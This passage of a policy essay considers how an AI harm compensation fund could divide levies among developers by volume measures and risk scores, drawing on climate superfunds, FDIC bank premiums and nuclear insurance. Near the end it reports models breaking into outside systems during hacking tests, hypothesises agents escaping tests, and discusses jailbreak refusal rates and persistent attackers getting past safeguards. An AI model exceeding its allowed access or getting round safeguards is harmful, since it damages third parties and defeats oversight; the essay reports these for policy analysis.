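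Volume is an unusually good basis for apportioning responsibility for harm from carbon dioxide and the drug DES, because a given amount of either does the same damage whichever company it came from.

Two drafting details in the Vermont law would be useful for AI. If one company extracted oil and another refined it, the refiner can ask for a lower charge so that the state doesn't count the same oil twice. An AI fund would face the same problem when a start-up resells access to C's model, since both companies could report the same work. The fund could avoid this by charging only C. Vermont also adds part of a company's emissions to those of any shareholder that owns at least 10 percent of it. A similar rule would apply to technology companies that own large minority stakes in frontier developers.

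Neither state has collected anything. New York's law would have raised $75 billion over 25 years, but federal judge Brenda Sannes blocked it on 31 August 2026. She held that the Clean Air Act does not let a state impose this kind of liability for emissions from other states and countries (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*). She added that charging foreign producers would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs. Regulators had only just begun to work out what each company owed (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). A second federal judge ruled against the law in September (Law360, *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*).

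The challenge to Vermont's law came before a judge in March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026) and was still undecided in late October (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Tests State Laws*). In a related case, the Supreme Court is considering whether federal law blocks state lawsuits over climate damage. Its decision may not come until spring 2027 and could end all such state efforts (Winters, 2026, *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*).

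These rulings don't directly threaten an AI fund, because no federal law regulates AI as the Clean Air Act regulates air pollution. But a state that split its costs by developers' worldwide volume would invite similar arguments, especially if it charged Chinese companies. Counting only use within the state, or leaving the fund to Congress, would be safer.

### What an AI fund could count

A developer's levy can be many times larger under one measure than under another. Suppose A runs a popular chatbot and D mainly sells agents to businesses. The pot is still $1,000 million, and the table shows invented levies, in millions of dollars, under six measures.

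| Volume measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train models | 350 | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| Computation used to run models | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Tokens | 560 | 270 | 140 | 30 |
| Revenue | 450 | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Users | 700 | 200 | 90 | 10 |
| Agent hours | 350 | 300 | 150 | 200 |

D would owe 20 times as much if the levy were charged on agent hours instead of users. Each developer will therefore lobby for the measure that lowers its own contribution, so the fund needs a better basis for choosing than developers' preferences.

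### Training computation

Developers already have to track training computation to know whether they fall under laws that use it as a threshold. An auditor can check a developer's figure against records of the training run and, if the developer rented its computers, the cloud company's bills.

Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, so it is most relevant to harms that need a very capable model, such as a sophisticated cyberattack. A levy based on it would also cover models that developers never release. But training computation does not measure how much people use a model, so two developers whose models took equal computation to train would pay the same even if one model served a few hundred researchers and the other served a billion people.

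Charging the levy on training would also make contributions vary sharply from year to year. If developer D trained a large model in 2027 and nothing in 2028, its share would rise and then fall, even though customers used the model in both years. The fund could reduce these swings by spreading each training run over several years.

A developer could reduce the training it is charged for by starting from someone else's open-weight model, because the original developer has already done most of the training. It could also train a small model to imitate a larger one or, as described earlier, let a smaller model work longer on each task. If the fund charges only for training, developers will shift work from training models to running them.

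### Computation used to run models

Every answer a model gives takes computing power, so a levy on the computation used to run models would rise with use. It would also give more weight to larger models, which need more computation for each word and can usually do more, including more harm.

Other companies can help check a developer's volume. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented to a developer and for how long. If a developer has its own data centres, the power company meters the electricity they use. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a House bill that would tax electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The bill's sponsor, Representative Andrea Salinas, expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity.

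Electricity use alone would be too crude a measure for a compensation fund, because data centres also stream films and store hospital records, and newer chips do more computation with the same power. It is more useful as a check on the computation that developers report. If developer D reported a tenth of the computation that its data centre drew enough power to do, the fund would know to investigate.

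This measure's greatest weakness is that a developer can lower its count by becoming more efficient. Suppose B finds a way to produce the same answers with half the computation. Its customers use its models as much as before and the risk of harm is no lower, but its volume falls from 30 units to 15, and the industry's total falls from 100 to 85. B's levy drops from $300 million to $176 million, while A's rises to $588 million, C's to $176 million and D's to $59 million.

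If all four developers doubled their efficiency, however, their shares would stay the same. A fund that divides a fixed total therefore has an advantage over a fixed-rate tax, whose revenue would fall by half. Efficiency changes the shares only when some developers improve faster than others, and good methods often spread quickly.

The fund would also have to define what counts as an operation. Chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and a developer that switched to less precise numbers might do more operations with the same chips. A table for converting between levels of precision could deal with this, but officials would have to keep it up to date.

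### Tokens

A token is a chunk of text that a model processes, often a word or part of one. Business customers commonly pay by the token, so developers already count them, and an auditor can compare the count with customers' bills. Customers' interest in low bills makes it harder for a developer to inflate the count. But the fund needs to catch counts that are too low, and customers have no reason to complain about those.

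Token counts are a reasonable guide to harms that grow with the amount of text, such as bad advice, defamation and fraudulent messages. They are a poor guide to rare, severe harms, because a few hundred tokens could help someone make a weapon, while a company could use billions to sort invoices with little risk of such harm.

Tokens also differ in size between models, because each developer decides how its models divide text. If A redesigned its system so that each token held 25 percent more text, it would need 20 percent fewer tokens for the same work, and its levy in the table would fall from $560 million to about $505 million. The fund could count characters instead, but images, sound and mouse clicks don't have characters.

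If the levy is charged on tokens, the fund has to decide which tokens to count. An agent may reread a long document at every step, and the fund could count the document once or every time it is read. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, and the fund has to decide whether to count that text even though the customer may never see it. A simple token count would also treat a token from a tiny model that corrects spelling the same as one from the most capable model on the market.

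US legislators have tried to solve part of this counting problem in the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on 6 August 2026. The bill would pay for jobs rather than compensation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044)* (2026), it would impose an excise tax on foundation models, meaning general-purpose AI models.

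The bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. A company would pay either a tax on the value of its tokens, starting at 2 percent, or a tax on its AI revenue, starting at 3 percent, whichever is greater. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, the revenue tax would also apply to some transactions with affiliated companies, and both rates would rise with unemployment.

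If the levy is charged on the value of tokens instead of their number, A cannot reduce its contribution by using larger tokens, because the same work is worth the same amount however the model divides the text. An expensive model's tokens also count for more than a cheap one's. But tokens have an obvious value only if someone buys them, so a developer that gives its model away or uses it internally would have to agree a price with the tax office.

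The option of taxing revenue limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in AI revenue, so it owes $300 million under the opening rate. The token tax would exceed that only if its tokens were valued at more than $15 billion, which could happen if the developer gave away or internally used many tokens and officials valued them at market prices. If officials valued those tokens at zero, the developer would pay the revenue tax.

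Casar had earlier proposed counting both tokens and computing power so that companies could not manipulate the token count, according to a report on puresource-news. This seems a better basis for a compensation fund because two records that should match are harder to manipulate than one, particularly when a cloud or power company holds part of the evidence.

### Revenue and users

Revenue is the easiest measure to audit, because accountants already check it and companies that overstate or hide it can face prosecution. It also roughly follows a developer's ability to pay.

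Revenue is less closely connected with harm. If A halved its prices and doubled its sales, its revenue would stay the same while its models were used twice as much. A chatbot can give dangerous advice even if most of its users pay nothing, and a developer that publishes a model's weights earns nothing from most copies. Safety work can even increase the levy if customers pay more for a model they trust.

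Companies can also easily move revenue between products. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to its office package and raises the monthly price from $30 to $35. It could report $5 of AI revenue, but if half the customers bought the package mainly for the assistant, the true figure is much higher. A company that funds its chatbot through advertising could likewise choose how much of its advertising income to count as AI revenue. The fund would need rules for dividing such income, and much of the levy would depend on them.

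The number of users is a more useful measure for harms that people suffer from their own conversations, such as emotional dependence or bad medical advice. It is much less useful when the victim is someone else, because one fraudster may harm thousands of people and one business account may run a thousand agents.

User numbers are also difficult to verify. App stores and companies that measure internet traffic can estimate the size of a large chatbot's audience, but only the developer can see all its accounts. The developer can also choose a definition of an active user that suits it. A bank that puts B's model into its own app might appear in B's records as one customer, even if ten million people talk to the model. If the fund charged per user, B would have an incentive to keep counting the bank as one.

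### Agent hours

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's software. A levy based on the hours agents work would track some of the harms that most worry insurers, such as an agent deleting a database or breaking into another company's network. These harms depend on what the agent does, which the amount of text it handles may not reflect.

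Hours, however, are not a reliable measure of how much an agent does. If D made its agents twice as fast, they would take the same actions in half the time and D would pay less. An agent may spend most of a day waiting for a person to reply. It may also start ten copies of itself, and the fund would have to decide whether an hour of their work counts as one agent hour or ten.

A developer can't always tell whether a request to its model comes from an agent or from a person typing. Customers often run the software that controls an agent on their own computers, so the developer sees only the requests.

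Counting actions might work better than counting hours. The fund could count each time a model sends a payment, changes a file or runs a command on someone else's system. These are the moments when an agent can do damage, and customers' own systems would hold records of many of them. But changing a shopping list would count the same as changing the settings of a power station. Until developers report action counts in a common form, the counts are better suited to adjusting the levy than to dividing the whole amount.

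### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The model can still cause harm outside the company, for example if an agent escapes from a test and attacks another company's computers, or if a thief steals the weights. An internal model may also have weaker safeguards than one built for customers.

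Revenue doesn't reflect a developer's internal use of a model at all, because the developer isn't selling anything. A count of users would add only a few thousand employees. Tokens and agent hours would work in principle, but there are no customer bills to check them against. Computation is the best of the six measures here because an internal model needs chips and electricity like any other.

Suppose D builds a powerful new model and keeps it for its own researchers. Running it takes 20 units of computation, on top of the 5 that D's customers use. If the fund counts only what customers use, D still owes $50 million. If it also counts internal use, the industry's total rises from 100 units to 120, and D accounts for 25 of them. D then owes $208 million, A $417 million, B $250 million and C $125 million.

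D could try to avoid the increase by classifying its internal use of models as training. The distinction isn't always clear, because developers often train a model by running it on a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The fund could count all internal computation unless the developer shows that it belongs to some harmless activity, such as a small experiment with no connection to outside systems. D would then have to produce the evidence, which only D has.

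An auditor would still need access to D's data centres, its cloud contracts and some of its logs. Developers will object that this access would reveal how they train their models. To limit this, an independent auditor could report only the final total to the fund, much as a company's accountants see every transaction but publish only the accounts.

Even a complete count would treat an hour of computation on the internal model the same as an hour on a customer's chatbot. A minimum charge could help when a developer has a dangerous model but very little volume. According to the IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024* (2026), the Supplementary Fund charges each member country as if it had received at least a million tonnes of oil, and ten countries fell below that figure in 2024. For AI, the minimum could apply to any developer whose model had shown dangerous abilities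 in a test.

### Using more than one measure

Computation used to run models, including internal models, is probably the best general measure. It rises with use and gives more weight to large models, and outsiders hold some of the records. It would miss copies of open-weight models that others run, so those would need the charge at release described earlier.

The fund doesn't have to use the same measure of volume for every claim. Suppose it expects $600 million of claims from chatbots and fraud, and $400 million from accidents involving agents. It could divide the $600 million by computation and the $400 million by agent hours. With the shares in the earlier table, A would owe $440 million, B $300 million, C $150 million and D $110 million. D would owe more than twice what it would if the fund used computation for every claim, because D sells mainly agents.

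A split like this ties the levy more closely to harm without requiring anyone to judge how safe a particular model is. It also gives developers two definitions to dispute instead of one, and an incentive to describe an agent as a chatbot. It would be worthwhile only once the fund had enough claims to estimate how much each kind of use costs, and a count of agent activity that an auditor could verify.

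## Scoring how risky each unit of volume is

A levy on volume alone charges A $500 million and D $50 million toward the $1 billion pot, however careful either of them is. To take care into account, the fund can give each developer a risk score, a multiplier for how much expected harm one unit of its volume carries compared with the average. The fund multiplies each developer's volume by its score and divides the pot in proportion to the results:

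levy of developer *i* = *T* × *vᵢkᵢ* / (*v*₁*k*₁ + *v*₂*k*₂ + … + *vₙkₙ*)

Here *T* is the pot, *vᵢ* is the developer's volume and *kᵢ* is its score. Suppose the scores are 0.8 for A, 1.0 for B, 2.0 for C and 3.0 for D.

| Developer | Volume | Risk score | Volume × score | Levy by volume alone ($m) | Levy with scores ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 500 | 348 |
| B | 30 | 1.0 | 30 | 300 | 261 |
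| C | 15 | 2.0 | 30 | 150 | 261 |
| D | 5 | 3.0 | 15 | 50 | 130 |
| Total | 100 | | 115 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

C has half of B's volume but twice its score, so the two pay the same. B's score of 1.0 is below the volume-weighted average of 1.15, so its levy falls by $39 million. Only the ratios between scores affect the levies, so the fund could divide every score by 1.15, making the average 1.0, without changing what anyone pays.

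D pays only 13 percent of this pot, although it accounts for 40 percent of the industry's total expected harm, because most of its expected harm comes from a catastrophe, which this pot doesn't cover. But D now has a reason to improve, since lowering its score from 3.0 to 2.0 would cut its levy from $130 million to $91 million.

### Multiplying and adding

A score usually combines several measurements. Suppose D's safeguards fail twice as often as the average, and each failure does one and a half times as much damage. Expected harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it does, so D's score should be 2 × 1.5, or 3.0. Adding the two excesses, 100 percent and 50 percent, to a baseline of 1 would give only 2.5. If D's safeguards never failed, multiplying would correctly give zero, while averaging the two factors would give 0.75.

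It is right to add the dollar amounts for separate kinds of harm. If each unit of C's volume causes $12 of fraud and $8 of agent accidents, the total is $20 per unit. If the industry average is $10 per unit, C's score is 2.0.

Multiplying risk factors also compounds their errors. If five factors are each 20 percent too high, the score will be about two and a half times the correct one. A weighted average of many ratings reduces such errors, but it also lets a developer offset a serious weakness with good marks for something unimportant. A fund should probably multiply only two or three factors that it can measure reasonably well.

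### How American regulators score banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) collects money from American banks for a fund that repays depositors when a bank fails. It charged every bank the same rate until 1993, when it began charging by risk under a law Congress had passed after a wave of bank failures. According to a later FDIC proposal, the law bases the charges on the probability that a bank will cause the fund a loss, the likely size of the loss, and how much revenue the fund needs.

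At first the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups, by three levels of capital and three levels of examiners' ratings. The safest group paid 23 cents for every $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents. Groups like these are easy to understand, but they treat every bank in a group alike. In 2010 the FDIC's staff recommended dropping the groups for large banks to draw "finer distinctions" between those banks.

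Bands would cause the same problem in AI. Suppose the fund counted any score above 1.0 and up to 2.0 as 2.0, and anything higher as 3.0. If C's score rose from 2.0 to 2.01, its levy would jump from $261 million to $346 million, but a developer that cut its score from 2.9 to 2.1 would save nothing. On a continuous scale, raising C's score from 1.95 to 2.05 would add about $10 million to its levy, so C would also have less to gain from disputing a small difference.

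The FDIC now gives a large bank two scores, one for its chance of failing and one for how much its failure would cost. The first, called the performance score, is a weighted sum of three parts. Examiners' ratings count for 30 percent. The bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets, judged by its capital, earnings, loan quality and concentration in risky assets, counts for 50 percent. Its ability to withstand a loss of funding counts for the other 20 percent. The FDIC then converts the second score into a number between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies the performance score by it.

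The scorecard converts the total score into a rate with this formula:

rate = minimum + (1.4245 × (score/100)³ − 0.0385) × (maximum − minimum)

A bank with a total score of 30 or less pays the minimum rate, and one with 90 or more pays the maximum. Under the 2023 schedule, the rates before some final adjustments ran from 5 to 32 cents for every $100 of a bank's assets minus its equity. A score of 60 gave a rate of 12.3 cents. Because the formula cubes the score, lowering it by one point saves a risky bank more than a safe one.

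The severity multiplier can more than double what a bank pays. A bank with a performance score of 60 gets a total score of 48 if the multiplier is 0.8 and 72 if it is 1.2. If its rate applies to $100 billion, the bank pays $82 million a year in the first case and $183 million in the second. An AI fund could similarly score the chance of an accident separately from its likely cost. The FDIC also uses a different scorecard for the most complex banks, and an AI fund might need one scorecard for chatbots and another for agents.

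When the formula misses something, officials can adjust a bank's total score by up to 15 points in either direction under the FDIC's *Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011). Some discretion is useful because no formula covers every danger, but it gives banks something to dispute. The FDIC (2020) describes one bank that challenged a five-point increase, arguing that its bundles of company loans were less likely to lose money than their classification as higher-risk assets implied. The FDIC kept the increase because the original score had not fully reflected how many such assets the bank held compared with other large banks. For a bank paying on $100 billion, moving from 60 points to 65 would cost about $23 million more a year.

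There is some evidence that the charges affect how banks behave. The economist George Shoukry compared American banks whose premiums had changed at different times. Banks that stood to save more by being safe were more likely to become or stay safe than similar banks that stood to save less. He also found that the differences in premiums led some banks to exploit the rules.

For about a decade, though, the scores had little effect. After the main fund reached its target in the mid-1990s, Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-run banks with plenty of capital. More than 90 percent of banks then paid nothing until Congress changed the law in 2006, so becoming safer saved them no premiums. An AI fund that stopped collecting whenever it was full would likewise lose the incentive effect of its scores.

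### A narrow range in Europe

The Single Resolution Fund, which helps pay for dealing with failing banks in the euro area, uses the same basic formula as the AI levy above. It measures volume as a bank's liabilities minus its own capital and insured deposits. Its multiplier runs from 0.8 for the safest bank to 1.5 for the riskiest, so the riskiest bank pays less than twice as much per euro of volume as the safest. Under the FDIC's 2023 schedule, the highest rate was more than six times the lowest.

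A narrow range of scores limits the effect of a wrong score, but it also reduces the reward for being safe. If the AI fund scaled its scores proportionally to fit the European range, A would pay $439 million, B $284 million, C $195 million and D $82 million. A's levy would be $91 million higher than with the full scores, and D's would be $48 million lower.

The European scale is also relative. The safest bank gets 0.8 and the riskiest 1.5, even if the difference between them is small. This rarely matters much with hundreds of banks, but it would with four developers. Suppose D cut its original score from 3.0 to 2.1. It would still be the riskiest, so its multiplier would stay at 1.5 and its levy would fall by only about $5 million. C's levy would rise from $195 million to $225 million because C would now be close to the top of the scale, even though its models were no more dangerous. An AI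 fund should therefore use a fixed scale, on which a given failure rate always earns the same score.

A fixed scale still needs a floor and a cap, because a developer could otherwise pay almost nothing when the fund missed a danger, or a small company could be bankrupted by one mistaken measurement. But a developer beyond either limit pays no less after a small improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts this trade-off for reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts. The insurance required for each reactor depends on its capacity and on how many people live nearby, but is never less than $4.5 million or more than $74 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A reactor already at the $74 million limit would need no extra insurance if it were in a more crowded area.

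### How often scores should change

Banks' scores change every quarter, and LegalFix's copy of the regulation shows that the FDIC bases them on reports dated on the quarter's last day. A bank can therefore make its accounts look safer just before that date, for example by selling risky assets and buying them back later. A developer that knew when the fund would measure its safeguards could similarly tighten them for a week, so the fund should measure them at unpredictable times.

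An annual score would go out of date whenever a developer released a more capable model. The fund could avoid this by scoring models instead of companies. Suppose four of D's five units of volume come from an older model with a score of 2.0, and one comes from a newer model with a score of 7.0. The average is 3.0, as before. If D withdrew the newer model and moved its customers to the older one, D's average would immediately drop to 2.0. Separate scores would also show D which model costs it more per unit of volume.

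Developers could not plan if the scoring rules changed as often as the models. The fund could fix the weights for several years and still update each model's score as new evidence comes in.

### Inspections at nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers, which insures US nuclear plants against claims from the public, adjusts each plant's premium using an engineering rating. Its engineers visit the plants and review how well their owners run them. These inspections make the rating harder to manipulate than one based only on a company's own reports, and they can uncover problems that nobody has reported.

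The rating affects only the price of the first $500 million of cover for each site. Above that is a much larger layer, for which the owners of all the large reactors would share the cost of an accident equally, regardless of risk, up to about $158 million for each reactor.

A score based on inspections may still not measure anything useful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts individually priced premiums and monitoring among insurers' main tools against moral hazard, but notes critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. A compulsory fund doesn't compete for customers, so it has less reason to underprice. Box-ticking is harder to avoid, because it is easier for a developer to write a safety policy than to make a model safe.

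### A formula for nuclear suppliers

Nuclear suppliers and the US Department of Energy have long disagreed over how to score risk. Under an international treaty, member countries help pay for one another's largest nuclear accidents. The treaty gives American suppliers predictable liability rules abroad, so in 2007 Congress decided that they should repay whatever the US government contributed. Suppliers would pay only after an accident, and the law required the department to divide the cost among them using a "risk-informed assessment formula".

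In its proposal in the Federal Register (2014), the department estimated that the United States might owe about $70 million for an accident at first, and about $150 million if all 30 countries with nuclear plants joined the treaty. Only the company that obtained the export licence would pay, because parts manufacturers often can't tell whether their parts will end up in a foreign plant. The licence holder could then negotiate with its suppliers over the cost.

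The proposal contained two alternative formulas. One would multiply the value of a company's exports by 2 for the products most likely to contribute to an accident, and by 1 for others on a second list. In the department's example, a company that has sold $4 million of the riskier products and $2 million of the others has an exposure of $10 million. If all suppliers' exposures total $500 million, the company owes 2 percent of the bill, or $3 million out of $150 million.

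The other formula would first divide the bill among four parts of the industry. Companies that had led the supply of whole plants would bear 50 percent, equipment and technology suppliers 25 percent, companies that supply or transport nuclear material 15 percent, and service companies 10 percent. Each part would then divide its portion among its members. A company that had supplied one reactor might account for 4 percent of the first group's exposure and owe 4 percent of $75 million, again $3 million.

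Neither formula measures how careful a company is. Two manufacturers that sold the same kind of valve at the same price would owe the same amount, even if one's valves failed ten times as often. The formula based on export value could penalise quality, since a company that charged more for a better valve would owe more.

The department also had little evidence for its numbers. It based the four percentages on its own knowledge of the industry, after suppliers were reluctant to suggest any. It planned to count some sales back to 1960, because many foreign plants were that old, but acknowledged that companies might not have the records. The law required it to set the formula again every five years, so it could at least correct the percentages later.

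Suppliers wanted a limit on what any one company could owe, and the department considered limits of 5 percent or 25 percent of the bill, or a fixed sum such as $25 million. Companies below the limit would make up any shortfall. A 25 percent limit could be harmless in an industry with many suppliers, but with only four companies paying the AI levy, it would cancel the effect of the risk scores. A, B and C would each owe more than $250 million under the scores, so the limit would reduce each of their levies to $250 million. D would have to cover the missing $120 million, which would raise its levy from $130 million to $250 million, the same as the others.

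According to the Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018), the suppliers also criticised the technical basis for the weights, the amount of record-keeping, the use of sales from before 2007, and the difficulty of predicting what they would owe. Some objected to using the value of exports at all because the law didn't list it as a risk factor. Others doubted that the department could ever write a rule that was simple, fair and clear about costs.

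Many of the suppliers' criticisms were reasonable, although the suppliers had an obvious interest in avoiding the charge and some asked Congress to stop making them pay it. The department paused its plan to collect data from them, said it would look for the information elsewhere, and promised a revised proposal. It did not ask Congress to change the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the formula was still under development in February 2025, more than 17 years after Congress ordered it.

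The delay has done little damage so far because no accident abroad has yet required a payment, but an AI fund that expected $1 billion of claims next year could not wait. Congress could avoid a similar delay by writing rough starting scores into the law and giving the fund a deadline for replacing them. Developers would then owe money while they argued about the details, and those with high starting scores would have a reason to supply better evidence.

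### Why size is a poor measure of care

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests a formula that would divide a bankrupt AI developer's unpaid damages among its competitors according to how risky they are. The inputs could include computing power, revenue from AI products and parameter count, which is how many numbers make up a trained model. He compares this to how the FDIC charges banks, and hopes that developers would become safer in order to owe less.

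All three inputs mainly measure size. If D halved the rate at which its agents damage customers' systems, its computing power, revenue and parameter count might not change, so its levy would stay the same. But its levy would fall if it lost half its customers, even if it ignored safety.

Using one of these measures as a risk score would also count size twice if the fund already charged by volume. Suppose the fund charges by computing power and also makes each developer's risk score proportional to its computing power. Each developer's levy is then proportional to the square of its computing power. A would owe $685 million, B $247 million, C $62 million and D $7 million. D, which has the riskiest models, would pay less than it did when the fund ignored risk.

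The FDIC avoids this by keeping size and risk mostly separate. The base used to calculate a bank's payment rises with its size, but much of its risk score comes from ratios, such as capital divided by assets. If a bank shrank by half but kept the same mix of loans and funding, these ratios would stay the same. The equivalent ratios for AI might be the proportion of dangerous requests that get past a model's safeguards, or the number of damaging errors per million agent actions.

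Until the fund had better evidence, it could still use training computation as a rough guide to how much damage a failure might do, and combine it with a measure of how often safeguards fail. Parameter count would be a worse choice because developers often keep it secret and some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. Friedman himself warns that smaller models may become dangerous too.

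### Who would object

The scores lower A's contribution by $152 million and B's by $39 million, and raise C's by $111 million and D's by $80 million. All four developers would dispute some part of the scoring.

Developer A would still pay more than anyone else despite having the safest models. It would probably argue that a score of 0.8 is too high. If it could justify a score of 0.4, its levy would fall from $348 million to $211 million, so it would oppose any minimum score above 0.4.

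B would complain that its levy depends on other companies. If C improved its score from 2.0 to 1.0, B's levy would rise from $261 million to $300 million even though B had done nothing wrong. B would be right to object to this drawback of a fixed pot, which was described earlier.

C has the most money at stake. If its correct score were 1.5, it should pay $209 million, and the error would cost it $52 million a year. But C could save the same $52 million by persuading officials to lower a correct score, and hiring lawyers to do that might cost less than improving its safeguards. An appeal should therefore require new evidence about the model, and the fund should be able to raise the score as well as lower it.

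D would pay 3.75 times as much per unit as A. D might object that its models account for only 5 percent of the industry's volume, which gives the fund too little evidence to justify such a high score. That objection would be fair if the score relied on one or two accidents, but much weaker if independent testers had repeatedly got past D's safeguards.

All four could also complain that they can't check their own bills, because each levy depends on competitors' confidential volumes and scores. A German bank, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, raised this problem when it challenged its 2017 contribution to the European fund. In 2021 the European Court of Justice accepted that the fund's managers could keep other banks' data secret, but annulled the bank's bill because the managers hadn't explained it well enough. The court said they should have disclosed more about the calculation in summary form,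 such as the boundaries of the groups they sorted banks into.

An AI fund could explain a developer's levy without publishing other developers' scores. D knows its own volume and score, so it needs only the industry total of 115 to calculate that it owes 15/115 of the pot. An independent auditor with access to all four developers' figures could confirm the total.

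## Finding evidence for the scores

An auditor can confirm the industry total of 115, but not that D deserves a score of 3.0. That score is the product of two estimates. One is that D's safeguards fail twice as often as the average, and the other is that each failure does one and a half times as much damage. If the evidence can only narrow the first figure to between 1 and 3 and the second to between 1 and 2, D's score could be anything from 1 to 6, and its share of the $1 billion pot anything from $48 million to $231 million.

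An assessor can narrow the range by looking at what D's models can do, how well D's safeguards and security work, and how D is run.

### What the models can do

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published results from its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network had strong security controls and that nobody had planted a way in. Three OpenAI models tried to break in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated computer fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

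AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with them on. No security team was defending the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is therefore a fair guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, but a poor one to the harm that OpenAI's customers will cause.

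To turn such a result into expected harm, a fund would have to multiply four figures: how many people try to misuse the model, what fraction get past its safeguards, what fraction of their attacks then succeed, and how much damage each successful attack does. AISI measured only the attack success rate, and only for one undefended network.

A different test can give a very different score. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the models on 226 hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A fund that relied on Zero Energy would treat Sol as harmless, but using Irregular's challenges would give Sol about 40 percent of Astra's rating.

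The results of small tests also depend heavily on chance. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier AISI network in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the newer version may have been no better.

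Larger studies have the same difficulty. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a figure of 16 hours or more for an early Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is more than six times the bottom, as wide a range as the uncertainty in D's score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the problem is getting worse as models improve.

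The leading developers' models may not differ much in capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, after Mythos Preview, and the institute concluded that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models (dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). If A to D all have models of similar ability, most of the difference between their scores must come from other factors.

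For biological weapons, the most relevant evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. This comparison suits a levy well, because a fund shouldn't charge a developer for help that a search engine gives equally well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refers to "concerning results in bio uplift trials". But even a perfect trial would not measure how many people want to make a weapon, so the fund would have to ask experts to estimate that number.

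### How well the safeguards work

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use tricks designed to make a model ignore its rules, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 percent. Astra is therefore harder to misuse than Sol, although it is also more capable at hacking.

Which model is more dangerous depends on the target. Suppose 1,000 criminals each ask both models for help once, and the models refuse at the rates in OpenAI's tests. Astra helps 85 of them and Sol helps 410. Against networks like Zero Energy, the 85 criminals with Astra's help could get in, while the 410 with Sol's help would fail. Against poorly protected networks that either model could break into, Sol would do nearly five times as much harm. A fund that scored these two models would need to know which kinds of networks criminals attack.

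Criminals can also try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would get 59 percent of criminals past Astra's safeguards and more than 99 percent past Sol's. Sol's failure rate would be less than twice Astra's after ten attempts, compared with almost five times after one. But OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so later attempts may be harder than the first. An assessor should measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds, because the refusal rate for single requests makes both models look safer than they are.

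The assessor has to inspect a developer's systems as well as its models, because a filter can do well in an accuracy test while some requests never reach it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discovered in 2026 that it had overlooked a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological weapons for eleven months.

### How the developer is run

A well-run developer finds its own failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

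Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth incident in August while collecting files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A score based only on the number of incidents found would penalize Anthropic for searching more widely. A better score would give credit for searching and publishing, but deduct some because the first search missed an incident that Anthropic found only when an outsider needed files.

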